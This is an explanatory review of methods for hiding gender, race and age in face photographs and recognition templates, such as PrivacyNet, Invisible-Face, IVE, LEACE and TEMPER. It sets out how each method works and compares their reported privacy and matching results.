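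*Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks* (2023) shows that when an attribute determines the answer to a task, removing all information about that attribute reduces performance to random guessing. This result doesn't apply to face recognition because a person's gender does little to identify them, even though their identity determines their gender.

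*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) gives the broadest result. It proves that any list of numbers computed from someone's data, whatever the method, reveals some other property at least as strongly as it helps with its intended task. This is in addition to what the task's answer itself reveals, which the paper calls fundamental leakage. For example, if the list raises accuracy on the task from 50% to 80%, a factor of 1.6, an attacker can use it to guess some other property correctly at least 1.6 times as often as from the answer alone.

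The proof assumes that every possible answer has some probability for every input. That is reasonable for a question such as whether a face is smiling, on which annotators disagree, but it fits identity badly, because a photograph shows one particular person and even a blurred one could not show anybody at all. Stadler and colleagues show that when the input determines the answer, perfect protection is possible by their definition, since the software can output the answer and nothing else. For identification, that answer is the person's name, which reveals their gender to any attacker who knows them. The theorem also guarantees only that some property leaks, which need not be gender, race or age.

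Their experiments are more directly relevant to hiding several traits at once. They trained networks on LFW photographs, each to predict one of 12 labels, such as smiling or an oval face, and then had an attacker infer the other labels from the networks' internal values. The network trained to predict oval faces revealed a lot about gender. When they retrained each network to hide the label that had leaked most, that leak shrank, but in every case the internal values still helped the attacker infer some other label more than they helped the network with its own task. They call this a "whack-a-mole" effect. None of these networks was trained to recognise people, so the size of the effect in face matchers is unknown. The effect is still a good reason to measure how much race and age leak after removing gender.

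Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues (2021), in *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement*, noted that nobody had proved that identity and gender can be fully separated in a face template, and thought it would be surprising if they could. They argued that a protected matcher that keeps its accuracy must still give high scores to lookalikes, who mostly share a gender, and they based an attack on this. This problem arises whenever someone can compare templates, but someone who learns only whether a door opened gets a single yes-or-no answer, which reveals almost nothing about a stranger's gender.

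## How can a photograph be changed to mislead attribute classifiers but not face matchers?

Researchers train a neural network to alter photographs, using an attribute classifier and a face matcher to score each result. Training rewards changes that make the classifier wrong and leave the matcher's template nearly the same. PrivacyNet, the best-tested of these networks, misled several classifiers that were not used in its training, and matching stayed almost as accurate as before. But it was not tested against a classifier trained on the altered photographs, which is a harder test. When another method was tested this way, the classifiers still identified gender correctly 76% to 87% of the time.

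Mirjalili and colleagues note that altering the photograph has a practical advantage over altering the template, because an operator can run a stored photograph through any new matcher.

### From mixed faces to altered pixels

Othman and Ross's 2014 method of mixing faces hides gender well, but later tests showed that it badly damages matching. In 2015, Sim and Zhang tried to handle several attributes. Their method represents gender, age and ethnicity as separate directions and treats whatever is left over as identity, so that software can change one without changing the rest. It has no step that protects matching, and Mirjalili and colleagues found that changing gender this way also affected race predictions.

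Another approach exploits a weakness in neural networks that Szegedy and colleagues described in 2013. Tiny changes to an image, usually invisible to people, can make a network misclassify it with high confidence. To find such a change, software calculates how brightening each pixel would affect the classifier's output, then slightly brightens or darkens each one, whichever makes the correct answer less likely. Mirjalili and Ross used this against a gender classifier in 2017 with little effect on face matching, and Chhabra and colleagues extended it to several attributes in 2018.

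The software calculates these changes to mislead a particular classifier. Other classifiers rely on different details of the picture and often still give the right answer. Someone who posts a photograph doesn't know which classifier a stranger will run on it, so a method that works against only one is of little use.

### Semi-adversarial networks

In *Semi-Adversarial Networks*, Mirjalili, Raschka, Namboodiri and Ross approached this problem with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. They first averaged 65,160 photographs of men into one male face and 92,190 photographs of women into one female face. The autoencoder rebuilds each photograph in three versions, one blended with the average face of the person's own gender, one with that of the opposite gender, and one with a mixture of the two.

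The training penalty is the sum of three terms: one that grows as the rebuilt picture departs from the original, one that depends on a gender classifier, and one that grows as a face matcher's template changes. The gender term is low when the classifier is right about the own-gender version and wrong about the opposite-gender version. Without this pairing, the changes worked only on the classifier used in training.

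They then tested the opposite-gender versions on a commercial gender classifier and a commercial matcher that the training had not involved:

| Photo collection | Gender errors, original | Gender errors, altered | Gender errors, face mixing | True match rate, original | True match rate, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUCT | 5.1% | 25.4% | 53.9% | 99.9% | 98.4% |
| LFW | 2.8% | 18.8% | 46.1% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
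| AR-face | 9.3% | 26.9% | 40.6% | 95.0% | 90.8% |

The match rates are for a false match rate of 1%. Face mixing hid gender far better, but it reduced matching accuracy so much that the researchers described the mixed faces as de-identified. Their own method kept matching much closer to the original. They called the loss insubstantial, but that understates it for LFW, where the share of genuine pairs that the matcher rejected rose from about 10% to 17%. The loss may be partly because the matcher term applied only to the own-gender version, so it protected the opposite-gender version only indirectly.

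The commercial classifier was still right at least about three quarters of the time. The free program IntraFace did much worse, with error rates between 39% and 73%, but it had already been wrong on a third of the unaltered LFW photographs.

### How PrivacyNet works

PrivacyNet (2020) extends the idea to gender, race and age. Mirjalili and colleagues trained it on two collections together, because CelebA shows mostly white people and MORPH mostly people of African descent. Training uses four networks:

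- The generator takes a colour photograph and a set of target labels, such as "woman, African descent, over 45", and outputs an altered photograph.
- The discriminator judges whether a photograph is real or altered.
- The attribute classifier predicts gender, race and age group. It learns only from real photographs with their true labels.
- The face matcher, a ready-made network called VGG-Face, computes a template of 2,622 values.

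Let X be the original photograph, o its true labels, t the target labels and G(X, t) the altered photograph. Training adjusts the generator to make this total penalty as small as possible:

L = L_real + 4 L_attr + 4 L_match + 4 L_rec.

The realism term is

L_real = average of log(1 − D(G(X, t))),

where D is the discriminator's probability that a photograph is real. The term falls as the altered photographs become harder to tell from real ones. (In practice, the researchers used a variant in which the discriminator outputs a score instead of a probability.)

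The attribute term is

L_attr = average of −log P(t | G(X, t)),

where P is the probability that the attribute classifier gives to the target labels. Suppose the photograph shows a man and the target is "woman". If the classifier gives "woman" a probability of 10%, the penalty is 2.30, using natural logarithms. At 90%, it is only 0.11.

The matching term is

L_match = average of ‖R(X) − R(G(X, t))‖²,

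where R is the matcher's template, scaled to length 1. For such templates, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. A similarity of 0.96 costs 0.08, and a similarity of 0.48 costs 1.04.

The reconstruction term is

L_rec = average of ‖X − G(G(X, t), o)‖₁.

Here the generator receives its own altered photograph, along with the true labels, and tries to restore the original. The penalty is the sum of the pixel differences between the restored photograph and the original. This discourages the generator from discarding details unrelated to the labels. It also trains the generator to undo its own changes, so a stolen copy could help an attacker do the same, though Mirjalili and colleagues did not test this.

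To leave an attribute readable, the user sets its target to the true value. Gender and race can each stay or change, and age can stay or move to one of three groups (up to 30, 31 to 45, over 45). That makes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 combinations, one of which changes nothing, so PrivacyNet can produce up to 15 altered versions of each face. After training, the user needs only the generator.

### Tests on unseen software

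Mirjalili and colleagues tested the altered photographs on classifiers and matchers that were not used in training, with three photo collections that were also new to the network. They measured the gender classifiers' equal error rate, which is the error rate when a classifier misjudges men and women equally often. It rose to between 20% and 40% for a commercial program and above 60% for IntraFace and another program, AFFACT.

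If a classifier is wrong more than 50% of the time, an attacker who knows about the change can reverse its answers. At an error rate of exactly 60%, this would gain little, since the reversed answers would be right only 60% of the time. An attacker can learn more from the commercial program's answers. If it is wrong 20% of the time, they still reveal about 0.28 of the 1 bit in gender, without being reversed.

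The results for race were weaker. The equal error rate of a commercial race classifier rose from about 1% to about 20% on two collections and about 10% on two others, so its answers were still mostly right. The test covered only two groups, Caucasian and African descent, because the training collections had too few people from any other group. For two of the four collections, the researchers took most of the race labels from the same commercial program they were testing, which inflates its measured accuracy on the original photographs.

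A commercial program's age estimates were off by about 5 years on average when PrivacyNet left age alone. With "over 45" as the target, the average error rose to about 15 years on four collections and 20 on the fifth, RaFD, which contains nobody over 45. With "31 to 45" as the target, it barely changed. The average error doesn't show whether the estimates still ranked people correctly by age. If PrivacyNet made everybody look about 15 years older, an attacker could subtract 15 from each estimate.

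When the user chose to keep an attribute, gender and race classifiers read it with about as few errors as in the original photographs.

On a commercial matcher and two public ones, all 15 versions had curves of true match rate against false match rate close to those of the original photographs. When Mirjalili and colleagues retrained the network without the matching term, it hid gender better and produced more realistic faces, but matching accuracy fell sharply. The matching term therefore limits how much the generator can change a photograph, and its weight sets the balance between privacy and matching accuracy.

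Two later studies tested PrivacyNet. Rot and colleagues found that it reduced their gender classifier almost to guessing, while a newer matcher, CosFace, had an equal error rate of only 0.7% when comparing altered photographs with their originals. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible-Face*, rebuilt PrivacyNet from its published description and found that it also performed well against four commercial face analysis services. These results support the claim that PrivacyNet transfers to unfamiliar software.

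The evidence on face mixing is less consistent. In the 2017 tests, a commercial program misjudged the gender of 41% to 54% of mixed faces. The PrivacyNet paper reports that a commercial program misjudged gender more often with PrivacyNet than with face mixing, yet its error rate with PrivacyNet was only 20% to 40%. Neither paper names the program, so they may have used different ones.

### Realistic blends

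PrivacyNet's photographs can show visible flaws. In *Enhancing Gender Privacy* (2024), Rot and colleagues designed PriDSS to hide only gender, in pictures that look real to people. It uses StyleGAN2, a network that generates realistic faces from lists of numbers. PriDSS blends the lists for two faces to generate a new picture. The eyes, nose, mouth, hair and background come from the original face, and broader features, such as smooth skin or a beard, come from a generated face of the opposite gender.

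PriDSS makes several blends with different generated faces and gives each a score:

score = |2P(male) − 1| − similarity,

where P(male) is a gender classifier's output and the similarity compares the blend's template with the original's. The lowest score wins. The paper shows three blends of one woman with different men:

| Similarity to the original | P(male) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.711 | 0.596 | −0.519 |
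| 0.707 | 0.546 | −0.615 |
| 0.682 | 0.490 | −0.662 |

By this rule, PriDSS would choose the blend that resembles the woman least, because the classifier is almost perfectly unsure about it.

On 2,000 test faces, the area under the curve for gender was 0.59, compared with 0.54 for PrivacyNet and 0.5 for blind guessing. The pictures looked much more realistic than PrivacyNet's, with a Fréchet Inception Distance of 25.4 against 57.5. But the equal error rate for matching was 6.8%, almost ten times PrivacyNet's 0.7%.

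Even that figure is probably optimistic. StyleGAN2 generated all 2,000 faces, so no face had a second photograph, and the matcher compared each altered picture with its own original, in the same pose and light. To protect a real photograph, the software would first have to find the numbers that make StyleGAN2 reproduce it, and would probably lose some of the likeness. Rot and colleagues also don't say whether the classifier that picks the blends is different from DeepFace, which tested them. If it is the same, the 0.59 is little evidence of how the method would perform against unfamiliar classifiers.

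### The altered photograph still has a template

PrivacyNet's tests could not detect a problem with its matching term, which pulls the altered photograph's template towards the original's. Original templates reveal gender and race, so if the term reached zero, an attacker could run the altered photograph through the same matcher and read gender from its template as easily as before. The term stays above zero in practice, and other matchers compute different templates, so some protection may remain. PriDSS has the same problem because it favours blends whose templates resemble the original's.

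*FaceLinkGen* (2026) studied a related type of system, which turns photographs into data that a matcher can recognise but people can't. Faces regenerated from that data still showed the person's age, gender and skin colour.

Rezgui, Strisciuglio and Veldhuis, in *Enhancing Soft Biometric Face Template Privacy with Mutual Information-Based Image Attacks*, a 2024 workshop paper, noted that earlier image methods aimed only at classifiers that read the photograph. They altered the photograph so that its template would reveal less about gender. To do so, they needed an estimate of the mutual information between templates and gender, so they trained a small network to predict gender from ArcFace templates and calculated

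Î = (1/N) Σᵢ [log q(yᵢ|fᵢ) − (1/N) Σⱼ log q(yⱼ|fᵢ)].

Here fᵢ is the template of face i, yᵢ is that person's gender, N is the number of faces, and q is the probability that the small network gives. For each face, the formula takes the log-probability of the person's own gender and subtracts the average log-probability of everyone's genders. Suppose half of the people are women and the network always gives the true gender a probability of 90%. The estimate is then log₂ 0.9 − ½(log₂ 0.9 + log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.58 bits. If the network always gives 50%, the estimate is 0. The estimate can exceed the 1 bit that gender contains because the formula gives an upper bound.

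The software then changes the photograph x in a single step:

x* = x − ε · sign(∇Î).

The gradient ∇Î gives how the estimate Î would respond to a small change in each pixel. Each pixel's value is then changed by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction lowers the estimate. The calculation does not involve any gender classifier an attacker might use.

### Retrained classifiers

Rezgui and colleagues found that even tiny changes to photographs made a gender classifier trained on ordinary templates much less accurate. They also trained new classifiers on templates of the altered photographs, as an attacker with a copy of the software could do. When the changes exceeded a very low level, these new classifiers generally found gender easier to identify than in the original photographs.

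They suspected that the new classifiers had learned to recognise the added noise. The formula may explain why the noise would reveal gender. With equal numbers of men and women, the estimate becomes negative and keeps falling once the network gives the true gender a probability below 50%. A small step therefore makes the predicted gender uncertain, whereas a larger one reverses the prediction. The direction of the step also depends on the person's true gender, so strong noise can reveal the gender it should hide.

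The best step sizes were tiny, about 0.002 to 0.004, and left the photographs looking unchanged. With these, the retrained classifiers did worse than on the original photographs, and matching lost little:

| Photo collection | Gender accuracy, original | Gender accuracy, altered | Equal error rate, original | Equal error rate, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 85.0% | 75.9% | 0.48% | 0.62% |
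| AgeDB | 93.4% | 87.0% | 5.08% | 6.00% |
| ColorFeret | 94.6% | 76.5% | 0.82% | 1.17% |

Even these modest gains in privacy are probably overstated. The accuracy is an average over three fairly simple classifiers, whereas an attacker would use the best one. The researchers trained the estimator separately on each collection it then protected, and chose the step size using faces from the same collections. They also tested templates from only one network, the one for which they had calculated the changes. A different matcher's template might reveal gender as clearly as if the photograph had not been changed.

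Of the methods here with published test figures, this is the only one tested against attribute classifiers retrained on altered photographs. PrivacyNet, PriDSS and Invisible-Face succeeded against classifiers that had never seen such photographs. The large gap between Rezgui and colleagues' two tests is a good reason to expect those three methods to do much worse against an attacker who retrains the classifiers.

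### Work since 2025

The most thorough recent attempt to fool unknown classifiers is Invisible-Face. Yang and colleagues designed it for pictures on social media, where people want to look like themselves. It works in three steps:

1. The software looks for a small rectangle of the face that is still enough for classifiers to predict gender, age and race. It tries one rectangle after another, and sometimes accepts a worse one early on to avoid getting stuck.
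2. A generator changes the pixels inside this rectangle so that all the attribute classifiers used in training give wrong answers. To keep the change from fitting one classifier too closely, the software averages the gradients over several attributes and uses ten slightly altered copies of the photograph to steady them.
3. During training, another network tries to remove the change, and the generator learns changes that still work afterwards.

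Yang and colleagues count a photograph as protected only if the classifier gets every chosen attribute wrong. They calculated the changes using one of six classifier designs and tested them on the other five, where the success rate fell by an average of 17.2%. The success rates of other pixel-changing methods fell by 50% or more. The success rate was moderate against the services of Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Face++, which judged facial expression instead of race. It was the highest among the methods that make small pixel changes, but a method that visibly edits the face did better.

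A method can score well on this measure by reversing the classifier's answers. On CelebA, Yang and colleagues protected ten yes-or-no attributes at once, including gender, and succeeded on more than 86% of photographs. Each of the ten answers must have been wrong at least that often, so an attacker who reversed them all would be right at least 86% of the time. They acknowledge this problem for attributes with two values, but argue that reversal is harder for age and race, which they divide into more groups, and for attackers without access to the model.

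Rezgui and colleagues measured image quality and asked 30 volunteers to rate the results, but did not test a face matcher. The changes are small, at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels, and earlier work they cite found that small changes aimed at a gender classifier had little effect on a similar face recognition network. Face matching would probably still work, but this needs to be tested before anyone uses Invisible-Face for stored ID photographs.

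Other recent methods give the user more control and are meant to keep the person recognisable to a matcher. *Controllable face soft-biometric privacy enhancement based on attribute disentanglement* (Huang, Yao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separates the parts of a face's description that relate to an attribute from those that don't, and changes only the related ones. An operator sets the strength of the change with a single number. *Nagisa* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose a feature's new look by supplying a reference picture, and later rebuild the original photograph from saved codes.

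A secret key could also help against reversal. *SIDeR* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, RAPP (2023), which uses a stream cipher (a way of encrypting data with a key) to decide how a photograph's attributes change. The key also restores the original. If the key makes each photograph's gender flip or stay at random, an attacker without it can't tell which answers to reverse. According to Yang and colleagues, RAPP handles only attributes with two values, so it can't properly hide age or several racial groups.

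### Attempts to repair the photograph

An attacker can also try to remove the changes before running an ordinary classifier. In *PrivacyProber*, Rot and colleagues found that no method fully resisted this, though some resisted it much better than others.

PrivacyNet and PriDSS look harder to undo. Rot and colleagues tried to repair altered photographs by removing noise, filling in parts of the picture afresh, and rebuilding it with an autoencoder. The area under the curve for gender never rose above 0.55 for PrivacyNet or 0.603 for PriDSS, so the classifier was still close to guessing. PriDSS probably resists repair because it replaces the skin and beard instead of adding noise that could be removed. The test again used only generated faces and a classifier that had not been retrained.

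Yang and colleagues tested Invisible-Face against a stronger attacker, one with pairs of altered and original photographs. They trained three noise removers on these pairs, which reduced Invisible-Face's success rate by only about 10%. Filling in parts of the picture worked better for the attacker, but classifiers still got all three attributes wrong on 69.7% of photographs. An attacker with such pairs could also train an attribute classifier directly on the altered photographs, which the researchers did not try.

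Gaps of this kind are common. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, surveyed protective changes to images, mostly meant to hide identity or prevent copying. They found that researchers had tested most of these changes only against attackers who adapt weakly or not at all. They point out that the owner can't update the protection after publishing the photograph, while an attacker can keep trying new tools.

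Vision-language models are now among the tools that can classify gender, race and age, but the published tests of PrivacyNet, PriDSS, Invisible-Face and Rezgui and colleagues' method don't include any. Based on what Xing and colleagues reported, the protection may well fail against these models.

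## What happens when the revealing parts of a template are cut out?

Cutting out the revealing parts of a template makes traits harder to read, but only after removing so much of the template that matching also becomes less accurate. On modern templates, deleting the values that best predict gender or race works little better than deleting values at random. Methods that erase an attribute's direction from the template stop only the simplest classifiers from reading that attribute. Simply shortening the template, without using attribute labels, works as well as the targeted methods or better. All these methods work on the output of an existing face recognition network, so the operator doesn't have to retrain it.

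### Deleting the most useful values

Incremental variable elimination (IVE) is an early method of this kind, which Terhörst, Damer and colleagues described in *Suppressing Gender and Age in Face Templates Using Incremental Variable Elimination* (2019). It works in four steps:

1. Train a large set of decision trees to predict the attribute from the template. A decision tree puts each template through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is value 17 above 0.02?", and ends in a prediction.
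2. Score each template value by how much the tests that use it help to separate the groups.
3. Delete the values with the highest scores.
4. Train new trees on the remaining values and repeat until enough values are gone.

A value's score depends on how many faces reach its tests and how much each test reduces the mixing of the groups. For two groups, a common measure of mixing is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the share of women. It is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 if everyone has the same gender. Suppose 100 faces, half of them women, reach a test on value 17. The test sends 60 faces one way, 45 of them women, and 40 the other way, 5 of them women. The mixing is now 0.375 among the 60 and 0.219 among the 40, or 0.31 averaged over all 100. This drop of 0.19, weighted by the number of faces that reached the test, counts toward value 17's score.

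The trees need retraining after each deletion because different values can carry the same information. If values 17 and 203 do, the trees may use only value 17, and value 203 will look useless until value 17 is deleted.

Terhörst, Damer and colleagues compared IVE with eight simpler solutions and reported that it often strongly suppressed gender and age with a "negligible loss" of recognition ability. They assumed an attacker who knows how the protection works, which earlier work on photographs had not done. IVE can also handle attributes with several groups or a continuous range, such as age in years.

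Later studies did not always remove enough values to have much effect. *Distill and De-bias* (2021), a study of fairness in face matching, used IVE to shorten ArcFace templates from 512 values to 412. Öztürk and colleagues later removed 250 of the 512 values from their ArcFace templates, and the best attacker still identified gender with 95.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 96.0% before the cut.

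### Three attributes at once

IVE hides one attribute at a time. Running it separately for each attribute could remove too much, since the same values often help to predict several traits. Melzi, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-IVE*, therefore extended it to sex, age and ethnicity together. They tried three ways of combining the rankings:

- Variant A takes the attributes in turn. In each round, it deletes the top value for sex, then the top value for age, then the top value for ethnicity.
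- Variant B merges the labels into combined groups, such as "Asian woman aged 30 to 49", and deletes the values that best predict the combined group.
- Variant C scores every value for each attribute separately, adds up the three scores and deletes the values with the highest totals.

Each variant deleted three values per round for up to 170 rounds, which leaves two of the 512 values after the last round. The rankings came from Color FERET, a collection of 2,722 frontal photographs of 994 people. This is a small sample for variant B, because two sexes, three age bands and four ethnic groups make 24 combined groups, with about 41 people in each on average. Some groups must have been much smaller, because 62% of the images show white people.

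The tests used other collections, with 6,000 people for sex and ethnicity and 6,000 for age. Every five rounds, Melzi and colleagues trained new attribute classifiers on 70% of the shortened templates and tested them on the rest.

Deleting parts of ArcFace templates in ranked order hid attributes no better than deleting them in random order. After 400 deletions, a small neural network still predicted sex with about 85% accuracy and age with about 60%. On templates from MagFace, another face recognition network, ranked deletion left attributes easier to predict than random deletion did.

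IVE can work only if some values reveal much more about the attribute than others, and ArcFace's training does little to produce such differences. The training rewards similarity between photographs of the same person, and rotating all templates in the same way leaves every similarity unchanged. Information about gender can therefore be spread across all 512 values as easily as it can be held in one, and if it is spread out, deleting a few values removes little of it.

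### Rotating the template first

Melzi and colleagues tried to concentrate the information about these attributes in fewer numbers before cutting, using principal component analysis (PCA). PCA replaces the template values with new numbers, called components, ordered by how much they vary from face to face. The first component measures a template's position along the direction in which templates vary most, and each later component does the same for the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

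Suppose templates had two values that usually rise and fall together. The first PCA component would be their sum divided by √2, and the second their difference divided by √2, so a template of (3, 1) would become (2.83, 1.41). This step loses no information, because PCA only rotates the template. To delete the second component, the software sets it to 0 and rotates back, which gives (2, 2). The template still has two values, but the difference between them is gone. Multi-IVE does the same with 512 components, so its templates keep their original length.

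After this rotation, deleting components by rank hid the attributes better than deleting them at random, but it also made matching worse. With 300 components removed, the neural network predicted sex with 82% accuracy, age with 61% and ethnicity with 72%, compared with 50%, 33% and 33% for blind guessing. The equal error rate for matching rose by 32% between 200 and 300 deletions, and by another 140% between 300 and 400.

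Matching suffers because the components that vary most are also important for telling people apart, and the algorithm may rank them for removal. Melzi and colleagues therefore locked the first few components so that the algorithm could not remove them. At the end of the run, locking five components lowered the equal error rate from 34.5% to 13.6%, but raised average accuracy on the three attributes from 42.8% to 48.7%.

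Even the better of these error rates is far too high for practical use.

### What the average hides

The three attributes had equally large groups in the tests, so the average chance level is

(50% + 33.3% + 33.3%) / 3 ≈ 38.9%.

The final accuracies were therefore 3.9 and 9.8 percentage points above blind guessing. Even averages this close to chance can hide one attribute that remains easy to read, and someone who fears racial discrimination is not helped by good protection of their age. If age and ethnicity were exactly at chance in the run with locked components, the average of 48.7% would mean that the attacker still read sex with 79.4% accuracy. If sex and age were at chance, the attacker would have read ethnicity with 62.8% accuracy.

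Melzi and colleagues plotted the three attributes separately in their first experiment but reported only the average in the next three, which compared face recognition networks, variants and attackers. In these experiments, variants A and C behaved alike until the last few rounds. Variant B behaved oddly without locking: after 400 deletions, removing more components made both the attributes and the identities easier to read for a while. Melzi and colleagues suggest that the useful components had already been removed by then, leaving mostly noise.

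The attackers were also fairly weak. Each trained on about 4,200 templates, whereas Öztürk and colleagues had about 3.1 million. The figures above come from a neural network, which was the best of four attackers until about 300 deletions. After that, linear classifiers did better, by up to 3.6 percentage points for variant A, so the final averages somewhat understate the leakage.

### Erasing a direction

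IVE and Multi-IVE delete whole values or components. Linear erasure can delete any direction in the space of templates, including one that mixes all 512 values. Researchers developed it mainly for the internal representations of language models. Two versions are common.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) comes from *Null It Out* (2020) by Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues. It starts by training a linear classifier, which multiplies each template value by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. If x is the template and w the list of weights, INLP replaces x with

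x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w,

where the dot stands for such a sum of products. For x = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), w·x is 4 and w·w is 2, so x′ = (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1). The classifier's total for the new template is 1 − 1 = 0, and it is 0 for everyone else too. The classifier can no longer tell anyone apart.

A newly trained classifier can often still detect the attribute, so INLP trains another one, removes its direction and repeats. This can take many rounds and destroy other information. *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, reports an experiment on hiding parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in a language model. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, but a linear classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common category.

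LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, removes the revealing parts of a template in one step. It relies on a proof that linear classifiers fail if and only if every group has the same average template. A linear classifier's average score for women equals its score for the average woman's template, and the same holds for men, so if the two average templates are equal, the average scores are too. The penalties that researchers normally use in training are convex, which means that spreading scores around their average can never lower the expected penalty. The classifier can therefore do no better than give everyone the same score. The proof also shows that whenever the averages differ, some linear classifier can do better than that.

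The formula that makes the averages equal is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the average of all templates. The matrix W rescales the differences from μ so that templates vary equally in every direction. P picks out the part that lies along the differences between the groups, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts that part from the template. Among all methods that multiply the template by a fixed matrix and add a constant, this one makes the averages equal with the smallest mean squared change.

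*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction for an attribute with two values. For four racial groups, it removes at most three. In the parts-of-speech experiment, which had 18 categories, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360.

### Why linear erasure stops only linear classifiers

Two groups can have the same average template and still be distinguishable. Suppose each template has two values. Half of the women have (1, 1) and half have (−1, −1), while half of the men have (1, −1) and half have (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE would leave every template unchanged. But multiplying the two values gives 1 for every woman and −1 for every man. Unlike a logistic regression, a neural network can learn a rule like this.

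Even the protection against linear methods is limited, because the proof covers only the penalties used in training. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a linear score can still rank people by group when the groups' averages are equal. Suppose every man scores 0, three in four women score −1, and the other women score 3. Both groups average 0, but a randomly chosen woman scores below a randomly chosen man 75% of the time.

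In a 2026 test, Öztürk and colleagues applied LEACE to ArcFace templates and trained new attackers on the result. LEACE reduced a logistic regression to about chance level on both gender and race but barely affected a neural network. On gender, the logistic regression's balanced accuracy fell from 65.1% to 48.0%, while the neural network's went from 95.8% to 96.0%. On race, the logistic regression's fell from 41.2% to 26.0%, and the neural network's from 90.0% to 89.5%.

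INLP did no better. After 20 rounds, the linear attacker was down to 49.5% on gender, but the best attacker still reached 95.8%.

Matching accuracy was the same before and after LEACE, with a true match rate of 97.6% at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. Accuracy didn't fall because LEACE removed only one direction out of 512, which also left nearly all the information about gender in place, as the neural network's result shows. Researchers who tested only a linear attacker could have missed this and reported perfect privacy with no loss of accuracy.

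Belrose and colleagues claimed only that LEACE stops linear classifiers, which can, for instance, keep gender from influencing a simple model that predicts people's professions from their biographies. They conjectured that nobody can feasibly hide an attribute from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the data, unless they know in detail how the data was generated. The operator of a hiring tool can choose to use a linear model, but someone who steals face templates can use a nonlinear one.

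### Cutting without any labels

Shortening a template makes every trait harder to read, whichever numbers are deleted. To test whether attribute labels such as gender or race help, researchers therefore need a control that shortens the template by a similar amount without using labels. Öztürk and colleagues used two such controls. PCA truncation keeps only the leading components, and random deletion keeps randomly chosen template values.

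The table compares these controls with IVE on ArcFace templates. It shows gender leakage, with the equal error rate for matching in brackets.

| Numbers kept | IVE | Random deletion | PCA truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 54.2% (8.9%) | 55.9% (8.6%) | 54.6% (7.7%) |
| 22 | 59.2% (5.7%) | 60.6% (5.3%) | 58.4% (5.0%) |
| 42 | 70.6% (3.5%) | 73.3% (3.6%) | 70.7% (3.2%) |
| 62 | 82.4% (2.7%) | 83.2% (2.9%) | 80.5% (2.6%) |
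| 512 (uncut) | 96.0% (1.4%) | 96.0% (1.4%) | 96.0% (1.4%) |

Leakage was only 0.8 to 2.7 percentage points lower with IVE's ranking than with random deletion. PCA truncation hid gender about as well as IVE and made fewer matching errors at every length. This agrees with Melzi and colleagues' findings on smaller collections. However, Öztürk and colleagues trained IVE's decision trees on one average template per person, because using all 3.1 million images was not feasible. The original method uses every image and might rank the values slightly better.

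When both methods kept 128 components, Multi-IVE, which uses labels, had lower gender leakage than truncation (75.2% against 93.4%) but also a lower true match rate (90.2% against 97.0%, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000). Truncation to 42 components beat the 128-component Multi-IVE on both measures, with a leakage of 70.7% and a true match rate of 92.0%, so the labels' apparent advantage depended on comparing the methods at equal length.

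Locking components makes Multi-IVE even more like truncation. With the first five components locked and 506 removed, only those five and one other remain. Leakage was then 53.1% and the equal error rate 13.6%. Plain truncation to six components, which requires no ranking, gave 52.8% and 13.3%.

A method that uses attribute labels has therefore proved useful only if it keeps more matching accuracy than truncation at the same leakage. IVE and Multi-IVE mostly fail this test. For gender leakage between 54.6% and 91.0%, the two controls did better than every version of Multi-IVE and all but three versions of IVE. Öztürk and colleagues compared ten earlier methods, and only Multi-IVE's original paper had included a control of this kind. Some of the privacy gains that researchers credited to careful selection may therefore have come from shorter templates. Another drawback of using labels is that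 someone must first record the race or gender of thousands of people.

It is less clear why truncation hides gender so well. Öztürk and colleagues suggest that the number of components matters more than which ones remain, as long as nobody uses labels to choose them. They cite an estimate that templates from SphereFace, another network, vary in only about 16 independent ways, so many of the 512 values may be nearly redundant for matching. But the neural network attacker probably combines many weak clues to gender, and a short template contains fewer of them.

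Truncation gives only partial protection. With 42 components, the best attacker correctly guesses the gender of seven strangers in ten. If its errors are equally common among women and men, its guesses reveal about 0.13 bits about each person's gender, down from 0.76 bits for uncut templates. Race leakage at this length is 48.5%, almost twice the chance level. The matcher also rejects 8.0% of genuine pairs, up from 2.4%.

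Cutting further makes faces much harder to match. When truncation reduced gender leakage to 52.5% or less, the true match rate was at most 5.1%. When it reduced race leakage to 27.5% or less, the true match rate was at most 37.3%. Öztürk and colleagues therefore used truncation as the starting point for their method, TEMPER, which then trains the shortened template against an attribute classifier.

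## How can a template be trained to leave an attribute classifier guessing?

Researchers train two models in turn. An attribute classifier learns to predict a trait, such as gender, from templates. A transform learns to convert each template into a new one that leaves the classifier unsure but still matches other photographs of the same person. The operator then stores and compares only the new templates. TEMPER (2026) is the best-tested method of this kind. With templates of 42 numbers, it matched faces as accurately as simply cutting the original templates to that length, and it reduced the best attacker's balanced accuracy in identifying gender from 70.7% to 54.5%. It hides only one attribute at a time and works much less well on long templates.

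Like the cutting methods, most of these transforms work on existing templates, so an operator can convert a stored database.

### Training against a classifier

The usual name for this procedure is adversarial training. It repeats two steps many thousands of times:

1. Hold the transform fixed. Convert a batch of templates with known attributes, and train the classifier to predict the attribute from the converted templates.
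2. Hold the classifier fixed. Adjust the transform so that the classifier does worse, with a penalty for any loss of identifying information.

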